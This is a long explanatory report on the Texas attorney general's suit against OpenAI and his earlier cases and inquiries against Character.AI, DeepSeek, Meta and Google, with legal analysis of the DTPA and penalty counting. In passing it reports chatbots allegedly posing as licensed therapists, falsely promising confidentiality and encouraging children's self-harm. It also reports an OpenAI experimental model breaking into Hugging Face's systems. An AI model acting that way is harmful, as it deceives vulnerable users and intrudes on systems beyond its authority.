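# The Texas attorney general's cases against technology and AI companies before the OpenAI suit

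## The OpenAI suit and the consumer law it rests on

Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas and the state's chief civil lawyer, has spent several years suing technology companies over privacy, child safety and advertising. Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid $1.4 billion to settle one of these cases in July 2024, and Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025. On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He accuses them of deceiving Texans about how safe ChatGPT is and of failing to protect children who use it. The suit rests mainly on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices-Consumer Protection Act (DTPA), a general consumer law from 1973 that forbids practices such as winding back odometers and faking going-out-of-business sales.

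Texas attorneys general were policing companies long before that law. The state constitution of 1876 directed the attorney general to look into the charter rights of private corporations and to go to court when one exceeded its powers. The office gained antitrust powers in 1889. In 1973 the Legislature passed the DTPA and set up a Consumer Protection Division in the attorney general's office to enforce it. By 2016 about 80 statutes let the office act on consumer matters, according to *The Role of the Texas Attorney General in Consumer Protection* (Fincher and Davis, 2016). Fincher was in private practice, but Davis was then the state's deputy attorney general for civil litigation, so the paper is close to the office's own view of its powers.

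In these cases the attorney general is both lawyer and client. A private lawyer needs a client who has been wronged, takes instructions from that client and cannot settle without the client's consent, whereas the attorney general decides alone whether to sue, how to argue and when to settle. A family whose child came to harm after using a chatbot may be part of the state's account, but it does not direct the case. The cases are civil, so a company that loses faces a civil penalty, money paid to the state for each violation, and an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

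### The case in Collin County

Paxton's office filed the suit in a district court in Collin County, north of Dallas, according to *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026). He was running for the U.S. Senate at the time. Nine days earlier, eight other states had each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes those suits as coordinated and largely identical in wording.

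The petition, the document that opens a lawsuit in a Texas state court, names several OpenAI companies and Altman personally. *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), a post on the small AI news blog Bot Mutiny, describes its two counts in some detail. Under the DTPA, Texas alleges that the defendants failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, offered children unsuitable content without adequate age checks, and made false claims about the product's safety and reliability. Texas also alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust. The other count is under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act), a 2023 law that sets duties towards minors for certain online services. Texas wants a jury trial, civil penalties and a broad injunction that would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT. It seeks monetary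 relief of more than $1,000,000, but 101 violations at the top penalty rate would exceed that figure, so the figure doesn't show how much the state hopes to collect.

*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) calls suing the chief executive, Altman, by name "an unusual move". The wording of the DTPA allows for it, because the Act applies to any "person", defined to include individuals as well as corporations. Texas would presumably still have to show that Altman himself committed deceptive acts, not only that he runs the company.

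OpenAI gave no immediate comment on the day of the filing. A spokesperson later told Smalley that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT, reduce risks and build more safeguards, and that it wanted to work with Texas and other states on AI policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In this reply, the spokesperson addressed none of the particular allegations but hinted at a complaint that other defendants have made more bluntly, that a lawsuit against one firm is a poor way to write rules for an industry.

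No report has surfaced of any later step in court, such as an answer from OpenAI, a transfer to federal court, a motion or a hearing. But the news coverage dates from the days around the filing, so such steps may have happened since. As of those reports, no judge had ruled on any of Texas's claims, and they remain allegations.

OpenAI's conduct elsewhere suggests a fight over the forum. Florida has asked a court to declare ChatGPT and Altman a public nuisance, and OpenAI is trying to keep that case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Earlier defendants in Texas have had some success with arguments of this type. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, collect the examples. Their law firm represented Google against Texas, so they write from the defence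 side, but the court events they describe are matters of record:

- LG, the television maker, objected that Texas had shown no misstatement specific to the state and that its courts therefore had no jurisdiction over the company. The attorney general's office dropped the case in December 2025, before the judge ruled, and kept the right to file again.
- Google won on a similar argument in a Texas court of appeals in January 2025. The court held that it was not enough for Google employees to have directed the alleged misleading statements from afar. The parties later settled.
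- TikTok got its case moved from Galveston County to Travis County, which includes Austin. It argued that having users in Galveston did not mean it had "done business" there in the sense the DTPA requires.

A successful challenge to jurisdiction can end a case in Texas without any finding on whether the company deceived anyone, whereas a successful challenge to venue only moves the case. The Google ruling may matter most to Altman, because Texas would have to connect his own statements to the state.

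### How the Act works

The DTPA's core provision, section 17.46(a) of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, makes "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce unlawful and lets the Consumer Protection Division act against them. The Act's broad definition of trade and commerce includes advertising, sale and distribution, covers intangible property and any other "thing of value", and extends to commerce that only indirectly affects people in Texas. The Legislature also told courts to read the whole Act liberally to protect consumers.

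Section 17.46(b) then lists 34 specific acts. Many are narrow and were clearly included in response to past scandals, such as pyramid schemes, fake government invoices, and price gouging after a hurricane or other declared disaster. Others are general enough to apply to almost any product. Subdivision 5 covers claiming characteristics, uses or benefits that goods or services do not have, and subdivision 7 covers claiming a standard or quality they do not meet. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would easily fit either subdivision.

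The law applies less easily to a complaint about silence. Subdivision 24 forbids a seller to withhold information only if the seller knew it at the time of the transaction and withheld it to draw the consumer into a deal the consumer would otherwise have refused. Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers. To prove that under subdivision 24, it would need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and why they said nothing. Subdivisions 5 and 7 have no such wording about knowledge or intent.

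The list is not exhaustive in a suit by the state. The Legislature introduced it with "includes, but is not limited to" and asked courts to interpret the general ban using the list as a guide, alongside federal decisions on the equivalent ban in the Federal Trade Commission Act. The attorney general can therefore challenge a practice that nobody had thought of when the Legislature wrote the list, which is why the same statute appears in such different cases. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* against the hotel company Hyatt uses it to challenge mandatory fees. In May 2026, Paxton invoked it against Netflix and against Meta and WhatsApp within days of each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

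Under section 17.43, conduct that breaks another law violates the DTPA only if it also falls under one of the DTPA's own prohibitions or the other law declares it actionable under the DTPA. Three more Texas statutes recur in the technology cases, but the OpenAI suit, the state's largest AI case, has no count based on any of them. It relies on the DTPA, which is more than fifty years old. The Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act of 2009 (CUBI) requires consent before a company collects biometric data such as face geometry. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act of 2023 (TDPSA) is the state's general data privacy law, and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 (TRAIGA) is its law on AI systems.

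Under section 17.47, the Consumer Protection Division may sue if it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the Act, has broken it or is about to, and if it considers a lawsuit to be in the public interest. It must normally contact the target at least seven days before suing and describe the alleged conduct in general terms. The office therefore had to contact OpenAI by 16 October, unless it relied on an exception such as a risk that records would disappear. The court may issue an injunction even if the company stops the conduct after being contacted. Under section 17.42, a customer's waiver of DTPA rights is no defence against the attorney general.

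### What Texas has to prove

A consumer can also sue under the DTPA, but has much more to show. The requirements compare as follows.

| | Attorney general (section 17.47) | Consumer (section 17.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conduct covered | Any deceptive act in trade or commerce | Only the acts on the section 17.46(b) list |
| Must someone have relied on the deception? | No | Yes, to their detriment |
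| Must someone have suffered loss? | No, for penalties or an injunction | Yes: economic loss or mental anguish that the conduct helped produce |
| Warning before suit | Contact seven days ahead, with exceptions | Written notice 60 days ahead, for damages |
| Money | Up to $10,000 per violation, to the state | Economic losses, and up to three times that amount if the conduct was knowing |

Consumers can also sue on other grounds, such as breach of warranty. Suppose a parent paid for a teenager's ChatGPT subscription after reading that the product was safe. To recover damages for deception, the parent would have to match that statement to an item on the list and show that they relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Texas could sue over the same statement without calling the parent as a witness.

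Fincher and Davis explain the difference by comparing the state's case to an ordinary injury claim, in which a plaintiff has to prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. The government can generally win by proving only the first two. They say this is because the state sues to remove a deceptive practice from the market, rather than to compensate one person. For the same reason, the state can get an injunction more easily. A private party usually has to show harm that money cannot repair, but Texas courts have excused the attorney general from showing this in DTPA cases.

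According to Bracewell and Syed, Paxton's office reads the Act even more broadly, holding that a statement can violate it without reaching a consumer or having anything to do with consumers. They cite the state's case against Epic Systems, a medical records company, in which the DTPA claim concerns dealings with hospitals and never mentions consumers. These defence lawyers and the former deputy attorney general agree on the central point, that the state need not prove reliance or injury. The disagreement is about how far a statement can be from any actual customer and still count as a deceptive trade practice.

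One such dispute bears directly on the free version of ChatGPT. The DTPA defines services as something "purchased or leased for use", and a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services by purchase or lease. TikTok has argued that a free app is therefore not a service under the Act and that its users are not consumers. In January 2026 an intermediate appeals court refused TikTok's request to intervene before trial, and as of February the Texas Supreme Court had not decided the question. Texas has a decent argument from the text, because the ban in section 17.46(a) applies to "trade or commerce" and does not use the word consumer. TikTok's argument would not affect Texas's claims about the paid version of ChatGPT.

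Another difficulty for Texas is that section 17.49(e) of the DTPA excludes claims for bodily injury or death, with narrow exceptions. The state's petition refers to a Texas teenager who died after allegedly receiving drug advice from ChatGPT, and to shootings whose perpetrators had used the chatbot. Texas is not suing for damages on behalf of the dead, and the exclusion need not defeat a suit for penalties. The deaths alone might move a jury, but the statute punishes deception, so Texas would most naturally use these episodes as evidence that OpenAI's assurances of safety were untrue. To do that, it has to match a particular assurance to a particular failure.

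### Counting violations

Section 17.47(c) sets the civil penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation. A further sum of up to $250,000 is available where the conduct aimed to take money or property from someone aged 65 or over. Leaving that aside, the most a court could award is the number of violations multiplied by $10,000:

- 1,000 violations × $10,000 = $10 million
- 100,000 violations × $10,000 = $1 billion

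The smaller sum would be negligible for OpenAI if the company's value is anywhere near the $1.4 trillion that Texas states in the petition. The larger sum is on the scale of the Meta and Google settlements.

The rate is the same in both lines and is capped at $10,000 per violation, but the number of violations has no fixed limit. The Act does not define "violation", and Fincher and Davis write that the attorney general may treat each event or transaction as a separate one. Suppose a company posts one false safety claim on its website, and 1,000 Texans then buy subscriptions and have a total of 100,000 conversations with the product. For the same conduct, a court could award up to $10,000 if it counted false statements, $10 million if it counted subscriptions, and $1 billion if it counted conversations.

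In 2019, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* cut the maximum penalty from $20,000 to $10,000 per violation. This halves a defendant's total exposure only if the number of violations stays the same, so a lawyer who finds a way to count twice as many can cancel out the cut.

In *Avila v. State*, decided in 2008, before the cut, a Texas appeals court upheld civil penalties on evidence that at least 2,181 people had each paid the defendant at least $150, for a total of at least $327,000. If each payer counted as one violation, the maximum penalty at today's rate would be $21.8 million, about 67 times that total. Payment records made counting fairly simple in *Avila*, but a chatbot with a free version leaves no comparable record. Bracewell and Syed report that the attorney general can seek penalties for statewide harm without tying them to a number of affected consumers or purchases.

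A ceiling is not an award, of course. The judge or jury may award less than the maximum or nothing at all, and must weigh six factors:

- how serious the violation was
- any history of earlier violations
- the amount needed to deter future ones
- the economic effect on the defendant
- whether the defendant knew the conduct was illegal
- anything else that justice may require

The need to deter a very rich company supports a large penalty, and the economic effect on the company is little reason to reduce it. Consideration of earlier violations could help OpenAI, unless courts elsewhere rule against it first.

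Oddly, the DTPA caps the total penalty for violating an injunction but not for the original deception. Each violation of an injunction also carries a penalty of up to $10,000, but section 17.47(e) limits the total to $50,000, and a court can impose further penalties only for later breaches.

Nobody can say with confidence how a Texas court would count violations by a chatbot company. As Bracewell and Syed observe, technology companies tend to settle before anyone litigates the penalties, so courts have largely not tested the state's broadest methods of counting. That uncertainty helps Texas in negotiation, because a defendant has to take seriously a count that could produce a billion-dollar penalty, even if it thinks a judge would probably reject it.

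## How the office investigates, and its inquiries into chatbot companies

Chatbot companies hold much of the evidence that Texas would need against them, including how many Texans have accounts, what the safety tests found, and what employees knew when they advertised the product as safe. The DTPA lets the attorney general's Consumer Protection Division seek this evidence without suing or asking a judge first, by serving a civil investigative demand, which is a formal order to hand over documents. Paxton's office announced such demands in two chatbot investigations in 2025. News coverage and official announcements mention no Texas demand to OpenAI before the October 2026 suit.

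### The civil investigative demand

The division needs very little to get started. Under the Act, reproduced in Justia's *Section 17.61. Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), it only has to believe that someone may hold documents relevant to an investigation of a possible DTPA violation. That someone need not be the suspect. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The division writes the demand. It must name the statute and section under investigation and the general subject, describe the documents it wants with reasonable specificity, set a return date, and say which officials will inspect the documents.
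2. The division delivers the demand by hand or sends it by registered or certified mail.
3. The company complies or goes to court. A district court can extend the deadline, modify the demand or set it aside if the company shows good cause.
4. If the company does neither, the division can ask a district court to enforce the demand. Under the next section of the Act, which appears in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.62*, the court can make any order needed to carry the demand out. A final order can go on appeal to the Texas Supreme Court.

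A company that objects to a demand must file its challenge before the documents are due or within 20 days of being served, whichever comes first. If the division serves a demand on 1 June and the documents are due on 31 July, the company has until 21 June to object. An out-of-state company would probably file in Travis County, where the Act always allows such a challenge.

Some recipients consider this poor protection. A Texas legislative committee's analysis of House Bill 2846 records the complaint that they lack "effective means to contest" a demand or dispute its scope. The Act does let them go to court, so the complaint is presumably that doing so is hard. A large company might need most of the 20 days just to work out which documents it has.

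The demand can cover any document the state could obtain through discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides in a Texas lawsuit. For an AI company, that could include internal emails, test results and logs of user complaints. It could also include records of how many accounts the company has, which would help Texas propose a way to count violations. Section 17.61 covers only documents, while section 17.60 deals with reports and examinations.

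The division cannot show the documents it receives to anyone outside the attorney general's office without the company's consent, unless a court finds good cause. The division may use them to enforce the DTPA, including in court, but it needs the court's approval before presenting trade secrets there. These rules probably make companies more willing to cooperate. They also mean the public rarely learns what an investigation found unless the state sues.

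The division may personally serve a demand on someone in another state if that person "has engaged in conduct in violation of" the Act, and the recipient then counts as having submitted to Texas jurisdiction. A company could fairly object that the office is assuming the violation it is supposed to be investigating. The Act's wording alone probably would not defeat the kind of jurisdictional argument that Google won in 2025.

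An investigation can end in a lawsuit, a settlement, or no public action. The office began investigating Discord, a messaging platform, in December 2024, and Paxton sued the company in May 2026. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI products to hospitals, settled in 2024. One form of settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises specified conduct in a document filed with a court, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Section 17.61 does not require the office to announce that it has dropped an investigation and sets no deadline for finishing one, so the public may be unable to tell a dropped investigation from one that is about to lead to a lawsuit.

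### The privacy team of 2024

On 4 June 2024 Paxton announced a team to enforce the state's privacy laws. He said its concerns included companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" and those that collect and sell data without authorization (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The team belongs to the Consumer Protection Division, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Texas Privacy Enforcement Heats Up*. The same division therefore handles both privacy and deception cases, which makes it easier to start an inquiry under one law and continue it under another.

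The office said the team was "poised to become among the largest in the country" working on privacy enforcement. The team had two new statutes to enforce within three months of its launch, as the TDPSA took effect in July 2024 and the SCOPE Act in September. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saw no particular motive for the expansion and suggested that it owed more to money and willingness to enforce than to new legal tools, which seems to underrate the two statutes.

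A year later, the Texas Attorney General's office said in a press release that the team had investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies and sent dozens of notices of TDPSA violations. It also said consumers had filed over 2,000 complaints through a portal the office opened in July 2024. In the same release, the office called Texas "the watchdog for the nation's privacy rights" and credited the initiative with the Meta and Google settlements, although Paxton had filed those suits before the team existed.

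The release names only eight companies, so the office evidently does not publicize most of its investigations. The lack of an announcement about a company is therefore weak evidence that the office has not investigated it.

### Character.AI and fourteen other companies

In December 2024 Paxton opened investigations into Character.AI and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Two Texas families had sued it and its backer Google days earlier, according to the news site Futurism. The families alleged that its characters had sexually and emotionally abused their school-aged children and encouraged self-harm and violence.

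Paxton cited two laws. According to his announcement, the SCOPE Act forbids digital service providers to share or sell a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, and requires them to give parents tools to control the privacy settings on a child's account. The TDPSA sets notice and consent rules for companies that collect minors' data. A company could follow all of these rules and still run a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself. The office said it was looking at safety as well as privacy, but it did not explain how the two laws would apply to what a chatbot says.

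The office made one broad legal claim in the press release: "The protections of these laws extend to how minors interact with AI products." The Legislature had passed both laws in 2023, when public debate about children online was mostly about social media. The office was now announcing that it would apply them to chatbots as well. It gave no argument for this reading, and because it made the claim in a press release, nobody had an opportunity to answer it in court. Whether the SCOPE Act covers a chatbot depends on how the Act defines a "digital service provider," its term for the companies that have most of the duties under it.

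In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI, and one count asks a court to accept that the SCOPE Act applies to ChatGPT. The office had claimed in 2024 that both the SCOPE Act and the TDPSA apply to AI products in general, but the lawsuit has no TDPSA count.

The December announcement does not mention civil investigative demands, though the office may well have sent some. The office later said it had sent them in both of its 2025 chatbot inquiries.

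### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot app that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Paxton banned the app from his office's devices on 28 January and announced an investigation on 14 February. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Announces Investigation into DeepSeek* (2025), the inquiry covered the platform's privacy practices and DeepSeek's claim that its model rivalled the most advanced in the world, including OpenAI's o1. If that claim was false, it could violate the DTPA even if the company handled its users' data lawfully.

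Paxton also notified DeepSeek that its platform violated the TDPSA. The Act's penalty of up to $7,500 applies to each uncured violation, according to Crowell & Moring, so a company that receives a notice has a chance to fix the problem before it owes anything. MediaPost's *Texas AG Demands Info From Google And Apple About DeepSeek* pointed out that Paxton did not say how the app broke the law. DeepSeek would have struggled to tell from his public statement what to fix.

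The office announced civil investigative demands to Google and Apple, but none to DeepSeek itself. It asked the two companies for their analyses of the DeepSeek app and for the documents DeepSeek had to submit before they would offer it to consumers. This was practical because a Chinese company might ignore a Texas demand, and a Texas court would have trouble enforcing one against it, whereas Google and Apple do a great deal of business in the state. The same method would work against an uncooperative American company whose chatbot has a mobile app, because the app stores will have reviewed it.

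Paxton presented the case as a defence of American AI companies. He called DeepSeek a proxy for the Chinese Communist Party that meant to "undermine American AI dominance", and he promised action against companies "illegally undercutting American technology companies". The companies he was defending included OpenAI, which he sued twenty months later.

### Chatbots posing as therapists

On 18 August 2025 Paxton announced an investigation of chatbot platforms including Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots, this time under consumer protection law. The attorney general's office said in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) that the platforms may have engaged in deceptive trade practices by marketing themselves as mental health tools. It had sent the companies civil investigative demands.

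The office said that chatbots had posed as licensed mental health professionals, invented qualifications and offered counselling they described as private and trustworthy. It also said that chatbots promised users confidentiality, while the terms of service showed that the companies logged and tracked conversations and exploited them for targeted advertising and algorithm development.

Changing the legal basis made the case easier in some respects. A claim under the DTPA does not depend on whether a chatbot company is a digital service provider, and it covers adults as well as children. Texas also would not have to show that bad advice harmed anyone.

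Both companies rejected the accusation, according to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*. Character.AI said its characters are fictional, that it labels them as entertainment, and that it adds disclaimers telling users not to rely on them for professional advice, especially when a character's name includes a word like "psychologist" or "therapist". Meta said it identifies its chatbots as AI and that they encourage people to seek qualified help when needed.

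These replies raise the hardest issue for the impersonation theory, which is whether a chatbot's statements about itself count as the company's own. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, so the company may not have written the sentence in which a character claims to have a licence. Texas would have to persuade a court that the company is responsible for that sentence anyway, and that an on-screen disclaimer does not cancel it. The state has a reasonable argument on the disclaimer, at least for children, because a fourteen-year-old who asks a character whether it is a real therapist, and is told that it is, may well believe that answer over the disclaimer.

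The confidentiality theory looks stronger because Texas could prove it mostly from documents, using the chatbot's promise of confidentiality and the company's terms of service. A company could answer that it told users the truth in its terms, but accurate terms would show that the chatbot's promise was false. The company would again have to argue that it is not responsible for what its chatbot says.

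Complaints similar to both of these appear in the OpenAI case. When Paxton's office announced the suit, it described ChatGPT as "a tool that fakes human compassion to collect their data with no parental oversight", in a passage about minors that Klibanoff quotes. The claims about false compassion and data collection resemble those in the August 2025 inquiry, and the claim about parental oversight resembles the one from December 2024. The accusation against OpenAI is vaguer, though. If a chatbot claims to hold a professional licence, Texas can show that the claim is false, but it is much less clear what would prove that a chatbot has faked compassion.

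### What the inquiries produced

The known results are modest.

| Announced | Target | Law cited | Demands announced | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI and 14 others | SCOPE Act and TDPSA | None | Suit against Discord in May 2026; none against Character.AI as of mid-October 2026 |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek | TDPSA | To Google and Apple | No suit or settlement announced in the office's one-year account |
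| August 2025 | Meta AI Studio and Character.AI | Consumer protection law | To the companies | No outcome has surfaced |

The office counts DeepSeek as a success. Its one-year account includes the line "Protecting Texans from a Chinese artificial intelligence company that was violating Texas privacy law", which almost certainly refers to DeepSeek. But the account mentions no penalty, court order or promise by the company, and banning DeepSeek from the office's own devices would do little to protect the general public. DeepSeek may have changed something after the notice, but the office did not describe any change.

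The office's investigation of Discord led to a lawsuit about seventeen months after it was announced. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Paxton accused the company of exposing children to predators and deceiving users about the platform's safety. The investigation had begun under privacy and child-safety statutes, but here too the office ended up bringing a deception claim.

Texas apparently never sued Character.AI. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and two days later a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice in the case. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that, according to the notice, only Kentucky's attorney general had sued the company by then. Texas had announced its first investigation of Character.AI about a year before Kentucky sued.

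Other states' findings suggest that the Texas theories were plausible. According to the notice, state investigations had found possible violations involving weak age checks, misleading statements about safety, breaches of state privacy laws and chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that had allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. States had tried to negotiate terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy.

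It is unclear whether Texas took part in those talks. By November, 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale of Character.AI's user data, which included the chat histories of more than 21 million U.S. accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* does not include Texas, which is surprising because the state had announced two investigations of the company, one of them about how it used private conversations. Texas may have preferred to act alone, as it often does, or it may have lost interest.

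The inquiries may have had some influence without a court case. In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in a bankruptcy filing it gave "regulatory engagement" as one reason for its financial trouble, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It is impossible to say how much Texas contributed to either, because several other states and a number of families were pressing the company at the same time. The attorneys general in the bankruptcy case objected that the change for minors was voluntary and that the company or a buyer could reverse it at any time. Texas did not obtain a settlement or an injunction, either of which would have prevented a reversal.

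### OpenAI before the lawsuit

Two other sets of official inquiries into OpenAI came before the Texas suit. In one, New York served the company with a subpoena in June 2026 for a coalition of 42 attorneys general, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). The states wanted records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies, which are close to the subjects of the later Texas case. OpenAI replied that it had built age prediction and parental tools and did not allow advertising aimed at children. The states kept quiet about the details, and Condon, of the Associated Press, reported that none of the dozen attorneys general the news agency emailed about the investigation had replied. A coalition of 42 would include most states, but no published list of members has confirmed that Texas joined.

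In August, Texas publicly joined a group of 15 states, led by Iowa, in writing to OpenAI after one of the company's experimental models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the states said OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

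The August letter was not a civil investigative demand, so OpenAI did not have to hand anything over or go to court to object, although destroying records after receiving it would have been unwise. Later that month Alabama, another member of the group, served OpenAI with a subpoena under its own deceptive trade practices law, as the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced. Texas announced no equivalent. The letter was about a security failure, whereas the October suit is mainly about what OpenAI told consumers and how it treated children.

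Texas may still have sent OpenAI a demand privately, since it makes few of its investigations public. Under section 17.61 the division "may" serve a demand, but the DTPA does not require one before a suit. A demand could have let the office read OpenAI's internal safety reports before deciding what to allege. Otherwise, it would have had to build its case from public statements, news reports, other people's lawsuits and whatever users or former employees told it.

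Texas can still use discovery to get the same kinds of documents that a demand would have reached. The disadvantage is mostly that discovery comes later. OpenAI can challenge the court's jurisdiction before discovery on the main claims gets far, and if it wins, Texas may lose the case without having seen the company's records.

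## Privacy cases against Meta, Google and other data collectors

In its privacy cases, the Texas attorney general's office has accused companies of taking people's data without their consent and of misrepresenting what they did with it. It made both accusations against Meta and Google, which agreed to pay a combined total of almost $2.8 billion. Only the accusation of misrepresentation is easy to make against a chatbot company.

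### What the biometric law forbids

CUBI, which the Texas Legislature placed in section 503.001 of the Business and Commerce Code, took effect in 2009. It protects a short list of "biometric identifiers": retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and records of hand or face geometry. An ordinary photograph is not on the list, but the measurements that software takes from a face in the photograph are. A company that wants biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose must:

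- tell the person before capturing the identifier, and get their consent
- not sell or disclose it, except in a few situations such as completing a payment the person asked for or answering a police warrant
- protect it at least as carefully as its other confidential information
- destroy it within a reasonable time, and normally no later than a year after the purpose for collecting it has expired

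CUBI's maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, two and a half times the DTPA's. Texas can win without showing that a company made a false statement, because the company owes the penalty for capturing a face without asking. Like the DTPA, CUBI does not define "violation", so the total depends on whether a court counts people, photographs or individual scans.

### Meta's photo tags

The state did not take a CUBI case to court for almost thirteen years. The Meta suit, which Paxton filed in Harrison County in February 2022, was the first case argued under the law, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

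The Texas case against Meta concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature Facebook introduced in 2010. When a user uploaded a photograph, software analysed the geometry of the faces in it and suggested who each person was. The user could accept the suggested name or type in another (Clifford Chance, 2022). The Texas Attorney General says Meta switched the feature on for all Texans without explaining how it worked, and for more than a decade ran the software on virtually every face in the photographs they uploaded.

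Texas alleged that Meta breached CUBI in three ways, by capturing face geometry without informed consent, disclosing it to others, and failing to destroy it in time. The software also scanned people who had no Facebook account. This was probably the hardest fact for Meta to answer, because a company can argue that its users agreed to something when they signed up, but people without accounts who appeared in a friend's photograph had made no such agreement.

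The petition also alleged deception under the DTPA. According to Fortune (2022), Texas said Facebook avoided the word "biometric" when describing the feature because it knew the word would "scare people off". Clifford Chance reports a further allegation that Facebook never fully disclosed that it was using the data to train and improve its facial recognition. Texas also accused Meta of secretly scanning every photograph on Instagram, but Fortune noted that the lawsuit did not explain how.

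Meta told NPR that the claims were "without merit" (Michigan Public, 2022). *Meta's $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved* (Biometric Update) reports that Meta maintained it had complied with CUBI and had been clear with users about the feature. Meta had shut the feature down in November 2021, three months before Paxton sued, but this could do little to reduce penalties, which are for past violations.

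The potential penalty was unrealistically large. Texas alleged that Facebook had captured Texans' biometric identifiers "billions of times", and one billion captures at the maximum penalty of $25,000 each would come to $25 trillion. The $1.4 billion settlement equals the maximum penalty for only 56,000 captures, so it gives little indication of how a court would have counted violations.

Texas and Meta reached an agreement in May 2024, weeks before trial, and Meta continued to deny any wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Platforms to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Lawsuit* (2024). They filed a proposed judgment with the Harrison County court on 30 July 2024, and the judge approved it. According to the law firm Vinson & Elkins, the settlement resolved all the state's claims about Meta's collection and use of biometric data up to that point, without any admission of liability, and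 set up a procedure for Meta to notify the attorney general's office of current or planned conduct involving biometric data.

Meta is paying the $1.4 billion settlement over five years, and had about a month to make the first payment of $500 million. The money goes to the state treasury as general revenue, so the Texans whose faces Meta scanned do not receive it. In Illinois, by contrast, Meta agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle a class action by users under that state's biometric law. The Texas settlement is separate from the more than $1 billion that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay the state over child safety (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

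Because Meta settled, no judge or jury decided whether Tag Suggestions broke CUBI, whether accepting Facebook's terms amounted to consent, or what counts as one violation. Later defendants learned how much Meta would pay to avoid a trial, but they could still contest every legal point.

### Google's two lawsuits

Texas sued Google twice in 2022, and the two suits divide fairly neatly between the two accusations.

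In the suit filed in January, Texas alleged under the DTPA that Google "systematically misled, deceived, and withheld material facts" about how it tracked people's locations and made money from the information, according to Bracewell (2025). Google allegedly kept collecting precise locations even when users had switched location services off. A few months later, Paxton added a claim that Google had led people to believe Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode, would keep their searches and browsing from being recorded, according to Justia's *Google Settles Texas Privacy Claims for $1.4 Billion*.

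These allegations are that data collection continued after users turned off a setting, although they had been told, in effect, that turning it off would stop the collection. The allegations do not depend on any special protection for locations or search histories.

The October suit, filed in Midland County, mainly alleged that Google had collected face geometry and voiceprints through several products without notice and consent, in violation of both CUBI and the DTPA, according to ACC's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025). The products included Google Photos and Google Assistant, and the alleged violations went back to at least 2015.

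Google agreed in principle on 9 May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle both suits. It signed the final agreement on 31 October 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A Google spokesman said the deal "settles a raft of old claims, many of which have already been resolved elsewhere", and that the claims concerned policies the company had changed long before. Google admitted no wrongdoing. It had to update the wording of its privacy disclosures, but said it had already done so or announced that it would, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025).

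In 2022 Google settled with 40 states over location tracking for $391.5 million, an average of under $10 million per state. Texas received about 140 times that average from Google by suing alone, although its settlement also covered Incognito and biometric data.

The amount is more surprising because Google had been winning. In January 2025, an appeals court ruled in the location and Incognito case that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over Google. Days later, another appeals court held that Google could question the state under oath about its allegations in both cases. Texas appealed both decisions to the state Supreme Court, which paused the deadlines when the parties announced their deal. The parties apparently settled before the court decided either appeal.

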